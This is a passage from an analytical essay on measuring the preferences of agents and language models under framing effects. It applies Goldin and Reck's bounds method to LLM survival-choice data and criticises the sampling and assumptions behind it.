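Ranking one option above another only if the agent never picks the second over the first is too strict when the agent chooses partly at random. Even if it picks the first option 99 per cent of the time, a long enough test will produce an exception and remove the ranking. A tester can instead require a large majority in every frame, but must then choose a threshold and treat some of the agent's choices as errors. Under either rule, adding frames can remove rankings but cannot create them, so a tester who searches hard enough for misleading prompts can eliminate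 every ranking. The tester therefore needs to decide in advance why each frame should be included or excluded.

Such a ranking may not measure how well the agent is doing. Salant and Rubinstein regard choice and well-being as independent in principle, so equating them takes a strong assumption. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* disagrees with both approaches, arguing that frames themselves matter for welfare. If they do, a welfare researcher can't simply remove them.

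### Those who choose the same way in both frames

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, ask what can be learned about a population when each person makes only one choice, in one of two frames. They rely on four assumptions:

- The frame affects what people choose but not what they prefer.
- Which frame a person gets is unrelated to how that person would choose.
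- Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

In their illustration, 40 per cent of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent do when they have to opt out. By the last assumption, the 40 per cent who opted in would also have shared their data under the opt-out policy, and the 35 per cent who opted out would also have refused under the opt-in policy. So 75 per cent of customers are consistent, and 40/75, or 53 per cent, of those prefer to share.

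#### Working through the vote

The same arithmetic applies to the language models' choices about who survives. Excluding unusable answers, Wang and Zhang recorded 70 choices of B out of 1,542 (4.5 per cent) with the first prompt and 1,128 out of 1,474 (76.5 per cent) with the second. For now, we can treat each answer as if it came from a different person.

The second wording pushes towards B. The 4.5 per cent who chose B with the first wording would therefore also have chosen it with the second, so they always choose B. The 23.5 per cent who chose A with the second wording always choose A. Together, these groups are the 28 per cent who choose consistently, and 16 per cent of them (4.5/28) favour B.

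The other 72 per cent switch, and the data don't show what they prefer. The share of the population that really prefers B could be anywhere from 4.5 per cent, if none of the switchers do, to 76.5 per cent, if they all do. These bounds are the two observed rates, and they are too far apart to show which option most people prefer.

The results are weaker still if some people switch the other way, choosing B with the first wording and A with the second. Up to 4.5 per cent could do this. The consistent share would then be between 19 and 28 per cent, and between 0 and 16 per cent of that group would favour B. The bounds for the whole population would widen to 0 and 81 per cent.

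Switchers often split between the options differently from the consistent group. People who care most about a decision may be more likely to resist a default, so the consistent group may contain more of them. In pension data, Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship between how easily the default swayed employees and whether they preferred to enrol.

The other assumptions are doubtful here too. The two prompts omit different facts, so the wording may have changed what the options were. In both prompts, the cautious option is called A and comes first, so a model that habitually answers "A" would be counted as consistently preferring safety. Leaving out unusable answers also unbalances the groups, even though every model received both prompts. The GLM models, for example, contributed 159 answers with the first prompt and only 126 with the second.

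Goldin and Reck suggest that researchers can learn about the switchers by varying something that makes people easier or harder to sway without changing what they prefer, such as making some of them memorise a ten-digit number first. With language models, the obvious thing to vary is whether they reason before answering. If reasoning only made models harder to sway, it could not reduce the share of models that choose B against the pull of the first prompt. But that share was lower among the models that reasoned, so either an assumption fails or those models differed in other ways. A better test would switch reasoning on and off in the same models.

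#### One model asked twenty times

Wang and Zhang collected those 1,542 answers by giving each prompt to each of 82 models 20 times, at a temperature of 0.1. At such a low temperature, a model mostly repeats its most likely answer, so its 20 answers to a prompt are far from 20 independent decisions.

The calculation also assumes that each decision-maker has one fixed answer per frame. For example, ten models might always answer A to the first prompt. On the second prompt, five might always answer A and five always B, or each of the ten might answer A half the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so the formula gives a consistent share of 50 per cent for both, even though five models are consistent in the first case and none is in the second.

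The formula doesn't measure how often a single model's answers agree, because the model's answers to one prompt aren't paired with its answers to the other. The three DeepSeek models together chose B 25 per cent of the time with the first prompt and 35 per cent with the second. If one model answered at those rates, the formula would give a consistency of 25 + 65 = 90 per cent. But a randomly chosen answer to the first prompt would match a randomly chosen answer to the second only 57.5 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.65).

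The formula is also unnecessary here. Goldin and Reck designed it for people whom researchers observe only once, whereas a tester can give a model both prompts and compare its two rates. A model with DeepSeek's rates favours A under both wordings, but less strongly under the second. The Claude and Mistral models switched completely from A to B, so their responses do not support ranking either option above the other. The overall figure of 28 per cent does not show this difference.

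### Whether a preference lies beneath the frames

Asking what the switchers really prefer assumes that they have a preference, as Goldin and Reck do. They define a preference by how well an option serves a person's objectives, regardless of what the person chooses, so the frame can interfere with a preference that already exists. Slovic holds instead that the procedure often creates the preference. He asks how preferences can be defined, and in what sense they exist, if different procedures put the options in different orders. On his view, the switchers may have no underlying preference for the bounds of 4.5 and 76.5 per cent to describe.

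The estimate for consistent choosers is useful whether or not inconsistent choosers have preferences that matter. Goldin and Reck note that anyone who thinks they don't needs no further estimate.

A trained network doesn't fit neatly into either view. Unless training continues, asking it a question doesn't change its weights, so its dispositions to respond to each presentation, the whole of c(A, f), already exist before the question. But those dispositions need not contain a ranking of the options. A ranking may appear only when a tester picks a presentation.

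A tester can partly check whether a particular agent has a stable preference that framing biases or forms its preference as it answers. If the agent has one underlying utility, and a wording biases its choices by about the same amount for every option, the tester can measure that bias on some pairs and use it to predict choices on others. Accurate predictions support the idea of a stable preference. The tester can also show the agent both wordings, in both orders, and give it time to reason. A settled preference should lead to the same answer whichever wording came first. If the first wording still decides the answer, the agent is probably forming its preference as it goes.

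The answer may depend on the outcomes being ranked. Trhlik and colleagues' models kept nearly the same broad ranking of 50 outcomes in every writing task, as one would expect if something stable produced it. But the same models' ranking of deaths averted in different regions changed between tasks, so it is safer to treat that ranking as a product of the task until someone shows that it predicts choices elsewhere. Even perfect predictions would not rule out any of the four accounts of the coloured fruit. They would show that b is regular, but a regular b could still be part of what the agent values.

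Claims about an agent's preferences therefore need different amounts of evidence, depending on how far they go beyond the recorded choices.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Chose x here" | A record of the options, the exact presentation and the choice | Whether it would choose x again |
| "Tends to choose x over y in this frame" | Repeated choices in both orders, with memory and state reset | Whether another wording would reverse it |
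| "Ranks x above y in these frames" | A clear majority for x in every named frame, and a check that the frames describe the same options | Frames that nobody tried |
| "Would rank x above y in similar frames" | Correct predictions for frames left out of the fitting | Frames of a different kind, and other methods |
| "Values x" | All of the above, plus tests of recognition, agreement with a different kind of instrument, and a stated assumption about what counts as a bias | Whether that assumption is right |
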